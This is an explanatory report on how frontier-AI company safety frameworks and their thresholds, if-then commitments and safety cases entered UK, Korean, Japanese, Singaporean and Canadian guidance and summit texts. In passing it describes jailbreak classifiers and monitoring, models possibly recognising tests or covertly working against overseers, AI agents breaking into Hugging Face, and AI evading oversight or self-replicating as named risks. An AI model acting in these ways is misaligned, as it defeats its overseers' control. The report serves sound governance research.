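# How capability thresholds, if-then commitments and safety cases entered government guidance in the UK, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada

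## Capability thresholds, if-then commitments and safety cases in company frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At present these include Claude, GPT and Gemini, which write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Since 2023 the companies that build such models have published safety frameworks, which list severe harms the models might make possible, describe how the company will test for the abilities behind those harms, and state what it will do when a model has them. Three ideas recur in these frameworks. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. An *if-then commitment* is a promise that if a model reaches a named threshold, then the developer will apply named safeguards or halt. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a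 system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers in older hazardous industries wrote safety cases long before AI companies did.

Governments encountered these ideas partly through promises that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Officials in the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada have since written guidance, research papers and in some cases laws on the same risks. It is not obvious how far they copied the companies, adapted the ideas to their own approaches to regulation, or drew on other sources. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies, including those of Naver in South Korea and Cohere in Canada.

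### Why companies wrote frameworks in 2023

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first policy of its kind from any company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

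OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company wrote its framework well before models came near the abilities it feared, as a guide for recognising progress and planning a response. Writing it early made sense because nobody knew when those abilities would arrive. An if-then commitment suits that uncertainty because it requires little until a test comes back positive, and people who disagree about when danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

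In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic wrote that it hoped other companies would draw on its example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes this as a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a careful practice is workable, recruits and customers reward it, and rivals feel pressure to match it.

### The three ideas inside a framework

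A capability threshold describes what somebody could do with a model, or what the model could do alone. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, uses two levels. "High" covers abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" covers abilities that could open unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its first framework set them for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

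Wording like this is hard to turn into a measurement. Anthropic concedes that its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition twice between April and July 2026. In the July text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to run at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In the company's example, training compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. The July revision also specifies that the threshold has not been met if progress holds steady only because AI tools offset a slowdown elsewhere.

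Even better-worded thresholds would not cover harms missing from a framework's list. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's approach covers only named threats that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose damage is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, the same requirement also applies during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. This is presumably because thieves can steal an unreleased model, and a capable one can do damage from inside the company's network.

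The "then" in a commitment can also specify either a means (this list of security controls) or a result (risk below a certain level). Outsiders can check a list, but lists go out of date. A result lasts longer, but somebody has to judge whether the company has achieved it, and a safety case is meant to support that judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, illustrates the form. It argues that the company's models will not secretly work against their overseers, using eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, and another is that expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) is low. The report then lists limitations, including the chance that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

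METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside review that drew on extensive non-public data, shows that a safety argument can support a finding of low risk even when a model may have crossed a capability threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which Anthropic had not concluded.

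### One threshold from start to finish

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a threshold for systems able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A separate, higher threshold covers novel weapons, where a model would substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists on a well-funded team.

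The next step is to find out whether a given model has crossed the threshold. This depends on uplift, the difference between what a novice can do with the model and without it. The comparison needs a fixed baseline because novices can now use many other AI models. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests using a world that has only the best models of 2023 as the baseline. Otherwise, each new model would look harmless compared with the last.

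Anthropic's testing rules have loosened. The 2023 policy called for tests specified in advance and repeated every three months, with a sixfold margin between the tested models and the threshold. After a year the company reported that it had finished one round three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and that in one field the tests had not been designed to establish the margin. The missing techniques are the most worrying lapse because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is, though Anthropic judged the risk small. From October 2024 the company instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. By 2026 it said it could not specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations would be decisive.

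Suppose the evidence points to yes. The "then" is a package called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, which Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve on. Its October 2024 plan described four layers:

- Access controls set how strict the safeguards are for different users, so that a vetted safety tester can get exemptions that the public cannot.
- Classifiers, small models trained to spot dangerous content, score the user's request and the model's answer as the answer appears, and can intervene.
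- Slower monitoring follows. A cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- A response team patches newly found jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

ASL-3 also requires security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but Anthropic treats theft as the lesser worry here. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 must stop. It argued that the danger comes from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that works on almost any question is more likely to cause this than theft.

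Finally, the policy recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing the model. Much of that argument depends on how hard the classifiers are to bypass. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal attack method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties on the biological-weapons classifiers that ran from April to September. Meeting the goal makes the test more demanding, but does not by itself establish that the classifiers can withstand attacks.

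Evidence also comes from real use. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic has blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. These cases show that the monitoring catches some people, but not how many it misses. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the whole assessment is good enough. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

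### How the "then" has changed

Anthropic has made the largest change to its written policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, split that promise in two. One column of its main table now lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and another lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which, if one careful developer pauses and the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

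An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay under some conditions, which depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the rivals at that level have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. If rivals are close behind and lack strong safety measures, the appendix requires no delay, though this is arguably where an unconditional promise would have mattered most. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that nobody would follow, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

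OpenAI made its change in response to events. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, did not yet specify how the company would respond to Critical thresholds, according to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. It set out the intended result but not how to achieve it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

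Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The reasons were Astra and a break-in by OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and said it would revise the framework.

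OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and two days later the company released the model with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The threshold did lead OpenAI to halt some work. But the company moved from "cannot rule out" to general release in less than four weeks, and it decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient.

Google DeepMind has changed its framework less dramatically. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the fourth version, published on 17 April, adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains alongside the Critical Capability Levels. Its if-then commitments rely most on the safety case. No model can be broadly deployed until an internal governance body has approved a documented safety case, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The newsletter analysis *Google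 DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for its limited external accountability.

In the latest case, Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on what it expected of future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On 30 November it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4's plan for this threshold includes security research, internal monitoring and outside review, but no halt. Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. The pause therefore looks more like a new decision than the fulfilment of an earlier promise.

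### The kinds of official text

Anthropic now argues that its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is adequate. If this is done through national regulation, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. What a government can achieve by adopting one of these ideas depends on the type of document it uses to do so.

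| Kind of text | Who issues it | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Legal duties, often with penalties |
| Decree | The government, using powers in a statute | Legal duties; often supplies the numbers and definitions that the statute leaves open |
| Notice | A ministry, under a statute or decree | Technical detail, binding where the law above it provides for that |
| Guideline | A ministry or agency | No penalty of its own; describes what officials regard as good practice |
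| Voluntary code | A government, for companies to sign | A public promise without a legal penalty |
| Institute research paper | Staff of a safety institute, a government-backed body that tests AI models | No duty; may shape later tests and guidance |

Guidelines and voluntary codes are *soft law*. A *framework law* is a statute that sets general aims, establishes bodies and leaves most detail to decrees and guidelines. A decree can therefore impose a binding threshold on companies even if the act doesn't contain one.

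A company can rewrite its own framework at will. Anthropic's framework went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Anthropic addresses legal duties, such as those California's SB 53 imposes on frontier developers, in a separate compliance document.

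## How to tell copied policy from adapted policy

Political scientists call it *policy transfer* when policymakers in one place use rules or ideas from another. They have mostly studied governments that borrow from other governments. They have names for what can happen to an idea on the way, and several explanations of why officials borrow. Their work needs some adjustment for frontier AI, where much of the borrowed material comes from companies.

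### How much crosses over

Rose, in *What is Lesson-Drawing?* (1991), asked under what circumstances, and how far, a programme that works in one place can transfer to another. Rose argued that officials normally look for new ideas only when they are dissatisfied with the status quo, and that where they look depends partly on which places they think of as close to their own and on the networks that link experts. In Rose's terms, a government that copies adopts a programme more or less intact, while one that emulates adjusts it for local circumstances. A government may also combine programmes from several places, or use a foreign programme only as inspiration for something new.

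Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, distinguish four degrees of policy transfer: copying, emulation, combination and inspiration. They define emulation more loosely than Rose does, requiring only that the ideas behind a programme be transferred.

A ministry that pasted Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold into a guideline would be copying. If it kept the principle that dangerous abilities should trigger safeguards but wrote its own list of abilities, it would be emulating. Joining the threshold to an approval procedure from medicines law would be a combination. A ministry that read company safety frameworks, decided that AI needed rules, and then regulated hiring software would have taken little more than inspiration. Stone (2003) considers "pure" transfer unlikely, so whole policies that arrive unaltered should be rare. Single clauses are more likely to arrive unaltered,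 and most of the useful comparisons are between clauses.

Dolowitz and Marsh also describe three ways in which transfer leads to failure:

- In uninformed transfer, the borrower knows too little about how the policy works at its source. A government would make this mistake if it required tests every three months because Anthropic's 2023 policy did, unaware that Anthropic had since loosened its testing rules.
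- In incomplete transfer, the borrower leaves out parts that made the policy work. A threshold without classifiers, monitoring or anyone to respond to jailbreaks would be an example.
- In inappropriate transfer, the borrower pays too little attention to differences between the two settings. Anthropic's own executives judge its safeguards, and a statute with the same rule would hand that judgment to developers with no safety staff.

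### Why officials borrow

In sociology, *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) identifies three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate, often through organisations on which others depend. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads an organisation that does not know what to do to copy one that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from professionalisation, as people with the same training and networks bring the same ideas of good practice to different employers. Any of these pressures can lead an organisation to copy a practice whether or not it works.

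In political science, Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tried to separate motives statistically. They examined three types of anti-smoking rule in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, and found evidence for four mechanisms:

- Learning: a city adopts a rule because it has seen the rule succeed elsewhere. Success was hard to measure city by city, so the study used how widely other cities in the state had adopted the rule, which it treats as the "opportunity to learn".
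- Economic competition: a city holds back if a rule would send business to its neighbours, and joins in if uniformity pays.
- Imitation: a city wants to resemble a leader. The study's measure was whether the nearest bigger city had adopted the same rule.
- Coercion: a higher government forces or blocks a choice. Here that meant state laws, which made local rules less likely, above all where they barred cities from going further.

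Shipan and Volden distinguish learning from imitation with two childhood examples. A child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone touch it has learned from the action. A child who jumps off a garage roof because an older brother did has copied the actor without regard for the consequences. In their data, imitation was the shortest-lived of the four effects, and larger cities were better at learning and less prone to imitate.

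Both lists include coercion and copying under uncertainty. DiMaggio and Powell add the influence of professions, which may matter a lot in a field where experts can move between AI companies and safety institutes. Shipan and Volden add learning and competition.

Learning is a good reason to borrow a policy, but it requires evidence of results. Shipan and Volden could use wide adoption as a proxy for learning because cities rarely repealed anti-smoking rules and health studies found benefits. Without such evidence, they write, it would be harder to discern what cities had learned. Officials who encountered company frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024 had no comparable evidence. The oldest framework was eight months old, and nobody could show that it had prevented anything. Borrowing could still be reasonable, but the lack of evidence suggests that some early borrowers relied on the source's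 reputation.

*Understanding how policymakers respond to problems by learning from abroad* (Policy & Politics, 2023) summarises Aydin's research on Chile's anti-cartel reforms. Chilean policymakers looked most carefully at the United States and a few other rich countries instead of exploring alternatives, which suggests that policymakers may choose whom to learn from based more on perceived status than on what works.

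### How local officials reshape an idea

Motives explain why an idea arrives better than they explain how it changes. Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) describes that change as localisation, in which local actors rebuild a foreign idea until it fits their existing beliefs and practices. The concept comes from historians of Southeast Asia, who argued that the region's rulers had sought out Indian ideas of kingship that strengthened their own authority while keeping older beliefs about a ruler's spiritual energy.

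Acharya tests the account on ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which faced two foreign proposals in the 1990s. The first was for a security body covering the wider Asia-Pacific, based on a European norm of common security. The second would have loosened ASEAN's rule against interfering in members' internal affairs. Members accepted the first after some argument, formalised their security talks and put ASEAN at the centre of the new body. The second led only to weak policy instruments. Acharya argues that local actors could fit the first proposal to their existing beliefs but not the second.

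Adapting a foreign idea involves three operations. *Framing* presents the idea so that its value is clear to a local audience. *Grafting* attaches it to an existing norm on the same issue, as campaigners against chemical weapons did when they invoked the much older norm against poison. *Pruning* keeps the elements that fit and drops the rest. Acharya expects adaptation when existing norms are still strong but inadequate to a new problem, when credible insiders take up the idea, and when the idea leaves room for grafting. Usually, an existing institution takes on new tasks or tools and keeps its original goals.

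Applied to AI policy, Acharya's account of localisation gives a fairly definite prediction that officials who already rely on voluntary guidance will take the tests from a company framework, add them to guidance they already issue, and remove the promise to halt. Localisation is narrower than adaptation in the everyday sense. Acharya treats it as voluntary and lasting, whereas a government might adapt a text for tactical reasons or under pressure, and drop it later.

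### When the source is a company

Dolowitz and Marsh define policy transfer as the use of knowledge from "one political setting" to make policy in another. A company's safety framework does not fit this definition well. Evans, in *Policy transfer in critical perspective*, uses a broader definition, in which knowledge moves from one "sector or level of governance" to another. The review *Transnational diffusion* starts from the standard definition of diffusion, in which governments' choices depend on other governments' choices, and widens it to public and private actors. DiMaggio and Powell wrote about organisations of every kind, so their theory needs the least adjustment to cover such a framework.

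The harder problems in turning a company framework into law are practical. A company framework binds only the company that wrote it. The people who interpret it can ask the people who wrote it what they meant, and the company can redefine a threshold that proves hard to apply, as Anthropic has done. A statute has to bind developers who dislike it and whose lawyers will look for gaps. A framework also doesn't come with courts, inspectors or fines. Officials who want any of those must get them from somewhere else, usually their own country's law, so a company commitment that becomes a binding duty always combines the company's text with other sources.

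A developer also gains if a government adopts rules that it already meets and its rivals do not. This resembles the competition in Shipan and Volden's study, except that here firms are competing over a government's rules. States can coerce companies, but a safety institute with no legal right to test unreleased models needs the developers' consent, which gives them some influence over what the institute asks for. Showing that a particular company has used this influence requires evidence in each case.

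Finally, the source keeps moving, so "copied from Anthropic" means little without a date.

### Five questions to ask of an official text

The theories describe degrees of borrowing but not how to compare two documents. A reader can compare any guideline, code or statute with another document by asking five questions drawn from the parts of an if-then commitment.

1. Which term does the text use? "Safety case", "frontier" and "capability threshold" each have a history, and officials may keep the word, translate it or replace it with one from their own law.
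2. What sets off the duty? It may be a dangerous ability, as in company frameworks. It may instead be a *compute threshold* (a stated total of training calculations, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP), or the purpose for which somebody uses the system, such as hiring or lending.
3. What must follow? Possible answers include named safeguards, a required level of safety, a report, a halt, or nothing definite.
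4. Who judges the evidence? The developer may judge its own case, or the text may give the job to an outside assessor, a safety institute, a ministry or a court.
5. What happens on failure? The answer ranges from no consequence at all, through bad publicity, to a fine or a ban on release.

Terms are easy to borrow, so a shared term is weak evidence that a government adopted anything else with it. A guideline can include the term "threshold" without requiring anything of a developer whose model crosses one. A text can also contain a working if-then commitment without using the companies' vocabulary, and a search for key terms would miss it. The trigger and the consequence are the most important parts of an if-then commitment. With a safety case, it matters most who judges it, because an argument that nobody can reject is only a form of disclosure.

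### Evidence of where a text came from

The five questions measure how much two texts differ, but establishing that officials drew one from the other takes three further tests.

Citation is the most direct evidence of borrowing. If an official document cites a company framework, its drafters knew of the framework, although they may have added the reference afterwards for respectability. A missing citation proves much less, because statutes rarely have footnotes and officials can have reasons to play down a foreign source. Successful localisation can also remove the evidence of borrowing. Acharya describes how Soviet supporters of a defensive military doctrine revived a "defensive 'tradition' in Soviet history", partly to avoid seeming to borrow Western ideas.

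Another test is whether two policies share an unusual phrase or an arbitrary number. Scholars use shared mistakes in the same way to work out which manuscript a medieval scribe copied from, because two scribes seldom make the same odd error independently. The sixfold testing margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy would be a good marker, since nothing about the problem requires the number six.

A peculiar phrase can be much stronger evidence of copying than a common one, as some made-up figures show. If a phrase such as "severe risk" has a 90% chance of appearing when officials copied a framework and a 60% chance when they wrote independently, finding it multiplies the odds of copying by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. A peculiar phrase might have a 30% chance of surviving the copying but only a 1% chance of arising independently, so finding it multiplies the odds by 30. Korean and Japanese texts have to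 be compared in the original language, because a striking match in English may be the translator's work.

The last test is the order of dates, which can rule out a source more reliably than it can confirm one. A framework from July 2026 cannot be the source of a 2024 guideline. But the relevant date is when officials drafted the text, and companies sometimes show them their plans before publication. A company framework that resembles an older official text may instead be based on it. It is safest to compare the official text with the version of the framework that existed when officials were writing.

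### The tests applied to an invented clause

The following clause is invented and comes from no country's law or guidance.

> *Invented example:* Before releasing a frontier AI model, a developer shall assess whether it could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make a biological weapon. If it could, the developer shall send the Minister a safety case. The Minister may publish the names of developers that do not comply.

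The table compares it with the biological-weapons part of Anthropic's version 3.4.

| Question | Anthropic's version 3.4 | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Term | "ASL-3" for the safeguards, "a strong argument" for the case | "Frontier AI model", "safety case" |
| Trigger | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Almost the same |
| What must follow | Access controls, classifiers, monitoring, a response team, security against theft | A document sent to the Minister |
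| Judge | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The developer decides whether the model is dangerous; nobody has a stated duty to assess the safety case |
| Failure | No outside penalty in the policy itself | Possible publication of the developer's name |

The trigger is close to a copy of Anthropic's text, but the rest of the clause, including the minister's role and the naming of offenders, comes from elsewhere. This makes the clause a combination in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense. It is also an incomplete transfer, because a developer could find that its model helps novices make a biological weapon, email the Minister a poor safety case, release the model the same day and still comply fully. In Acharya's terms, the drafters have grafted the company's threshold onto an ordinary ministerial reporting duty and pruned the safeguards.

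The clause cites no source, but it shares the phrases "significantly help" and "basic technical background" with Anthropic's policy, which is unlikely to be chance. If the clause dated from September 2026, two months after version 3.4 of the policy, it could have come from that version. If officials had circulated a draft at the start of the year, the clause would have to be compared with an earlier version. The shared wording is good evidence of where the trigger came from, but not of where the safety case came from, since the drafters could have found that idea in many other places.

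### Common sources and common problems

Similar texts may have no connection with each other. Gilardi (2016) separates diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, which is the degree to which policies become more alike. Convergence can be a reason to look for diffusion, but it does not establish it. Diffusion also covers policies that governments abandon, so a bill that lapses can be evidence of it, as can one that passes.

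Governments may adopt similar policies because they face the same problem. Bennett (1997), in *Understanding ripple effects*, compared explanations for the spread of three devices for holding officials to account: the ombudsman, freedom of information laws and data protection laws. Two of the explanations attribute the spread to modernisation, through either the growth of the state or democratisation, and neither requires one country to copy another. Likewise, any government worried that novices might use a chatbot to build biological weapons will eventually think to ask whether the chatbot helps them.

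Shared unusual wording is fairly good evidence of copying. Two drafters facing the same problem can reach the same idea independently, but they will rarely choose the same odd phrase or arbitrary number.

Common sources are harder to deal with. Two governments that both set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP may each have taken the number from the US executive order on AI of October 2023 without looking at the other's policy. A British text that calls for a safety case may have taken the idea from the UK's offshore oil rules, which have required safety cases since the 1990s. A dozen ministries can pick up one company's phrase from an international declaration without ever reading the company's framework. In the made-up figures above, if the peculiar phrase has the same 30% chance of appearing through a common source as through direct copying, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 1, and the phrase no longer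 helps to distinguish the two.

A detail that appears in only one of the candidate sources can help identify where a policy came from. If an official text shares a feature with Anthropic's policy that is missing from every international declaration of the time, the declarations cannot fully explain the text. If everything in the text also appears in a declaration, the declaration is the simpler guess. Consultation papers, minutes and interviews with drafters can establish more, where they exist. Stone warns that causality becomes harder to trace as more people and organisations take part in a transfer, and frontier AI policy involves many of both.

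The objection is weaker against the five questions, because they compare what two texts require of a developer, regardless of how the texts were written. But a government that never looked at a company framework has not adapted one, even if its rules differ from the companies' rules on all five questions. Calling a text "adapted" therefore requires some evidence that it drew on a company framework. Without that evidence, we can say only that the texts differ.

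## International agreements that brought the ideas to governments

From October 2023, officials in Tokyo or Ottawa could learn about capability thresholds without reading Anthropic's policy, because the idea appeared in texts that governments wrote or negotiated, usually around a summit. Few of these texts contain a complete if-then commitment. A clause in a national guideline may be based more on a summit declaration than on any company's policy.

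### The UK's list of practices before Bletchley

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Five days before it opened, the UK Government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists nine processes that a developer's safety policy might include. The first is "responsible capability scaling", a term similar to the name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023.

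The content is also similar. A developer that practises responsible capability scaling sets thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and proceeds only when those safeguards are in place. It also prepares to pause training, or to cut access to a released model, if they are not. This is a complete if-then commitment. Officials wanted thresholds specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. They suggested lower buffer thresholds, so that developers would have to act before a model came near the most dangerous level. They also acknowledged that no set of tests could yet detect every risk reliably, and that developers might need to consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings.

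Anthropic's thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas the British paper uses "risk thresholds", which limit how much risk is acceptable and which developers then link to dangerous abilities. The difference matters because better classifiers can lower the risk from a model without changing its abilities. Developers would also tell the authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before release. As one possible standard for the remaining risk, officials offered "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase from British health and safety law that also governs safety cases for offshore oil platforms. In Acharya's terms, they grafted a new company practice onto a much older domestic norm.

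Before training a model, a developer could also send the authorities something like a safety case, an overall assessment "justifying why and how the training run is sufficiently low-risk to execute".

The paper kept the if-then structure intact, but its guidance was not binding. Officials called it a "potential menu", wrote that companies were best placed to judge what applied to them, and warned readers not to treat it as government policy.

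### Who prompted whom in 2023

Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, asked AI companies for their safety policies in September 2023, and six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) published theirs on 27 October, the same day as the British paper, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government had chosen nine headings for the policies, the first of which was capability scaling.

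It is much less clear whether the request produced any safety frameworks. The same press release describes capability scaling as something several companies were "already putting into action". Anthropic published its policy in the month of Donelan's request, and the policy was detailed enough that the company had presumably been working on it for some time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs after the summit, so the request may have hurried them, but the dates alone can't show that. When METR compared company policies in 2024, it found that only these three developers had made detailed commitments of this kind. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had all answered the British request but had not yet produced comparable frameworks.

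The tests for copying also suggest that the idea came from outside government. Officials traced six of their nine processes to promises that leading companies had made in July 2023 at the White House's request. Capability scaling is not one of the six, so those promises are probably not its source. That leaves Anthropic, or the evaluators who later became METR and were promoting "responsible scaling policies" in the same month. Both used that term, so the wording doesn't show which was the source. Companies and evaluators supplied the idea, and the government had a smaller influence in return by supplying a deadline, a set of headings and an audience.

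### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

Three days after the British paper, the G7, a group of large rich democracies then chaired by Japan, published the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems. The code lists eleven voluntary actions for developers, which include finding and reducing risks before and after release, reporting publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, publishing their risk-management policies and investing in security.

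The code's list of dangers to test for includes help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber abilities, and models that copy themselves or "self-replicate". The last item is unusual, and the companies' July 2023 promises contained almost the same one, so this part of the code probably comes from those promises rather than from Anthropic's framework, which was then about six weeks old.

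The code has no thresholds. It states that developers should not build or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, but it gives no criterion for when a developer must stop. It includes testing and safeguards but, unlike an if-then commitment, does not specify which test results would require which safeguards.

The OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries) has run the reporting scheme since February 2025. Companies answer a standard questionnaire on how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers without grading them. Companies can describe their capability thresholds there, but those that manage risk in other ways can take part on the same terms.

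Canada, Japan and the UK belong to the G7, while South Korea and Singapore do not, but leaders of all five endorsed the G7's Hiroshima code at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul Declaration, reproduced with its companion documents in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), favours the code over the companies' own promises. Leaders undertook to support the "operationalisation" of the code. They only "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had signed that day, and "note" is about the weakest verb in diplomatic drafting.

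### Companies and ministers at Seoul

Of these international texts, the companies' commitments, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), come closest to the frameworks. They define frontier AI almost exactly as the British paper does, but widen "models" to "models or systems". Since the UK co-hosted the summit and its paper came first, this is good evidence that the Seoul text derives from the British one. The phrase "risk thresholds" had by then become "thresholds", though these were still thresholds of risk.

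The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued their own statement, which also concerns thresholds. All five countries in this report signed it.

| Question | Companies' commitments, 21 May 2024 | Ministers' statement, 22 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" | Thresholds at which risks would be "severe" |
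| Trigger | Each company sets its own, with reasons and examples | Governments plan to identify them; help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight are named as possible severe risks |
| What must follow | Safeguards, a stated process and, "in the extreme", no development or deployment | Nothing when a model crosses a threshold; governments hope to have proposals ready before the next summit |
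| Judge | The company, with outside views "as appropriate" | Not stated |
| Failure | No penalty | No penalty |

If a risk is "severe", somebody should act, but if it is "intolerable" even after every available safeguard, the developer must stop. Donelan drew the same distinction in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which said that companies would establish thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would collaborate to set thresholds "where risks become severe". The ministers took on defining when a risk becomes severe and left the response to the companies.

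The ministers were tentative even about thresholds, the "if" in if-then commitments. The press release describes countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but in the statement itself ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". They did recognise a role for themselves in establishing "frameworks for managing risks" from frontier AI in their own jurisdictions, which gave any ministry that wanted to write domestic rules an international text to cite.

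The wording for the two dangers that ministers named came from different sources. The first danger is an ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, "as well as their means of delivery". This resembles company thresholds for weapons uplift, but the terms "non-state actors" and "means of delivery" come from UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which the same paragraph cites. Diplomats had attached a new worry about chatbots to an existing duty to keep such weapons out of private hands. The second danger, evading human oversight, had no treaty to draw on. Here the statement refers to "autonomous replication and adaptation", a term from AI evaluation research that the British paper had explained seven months earlier.

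The companies' promise is the stronger text, but it has gaps. A company can base its thresholds on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the setting of use "and/or other relevant risk factors", so thresholds are hard to compare across companies. Companies may also change their approach if they explain publicly why. Anthropic did this when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, but the new policy is harder to reconcile with the promise to stop "in the extreme", which makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind and careless.

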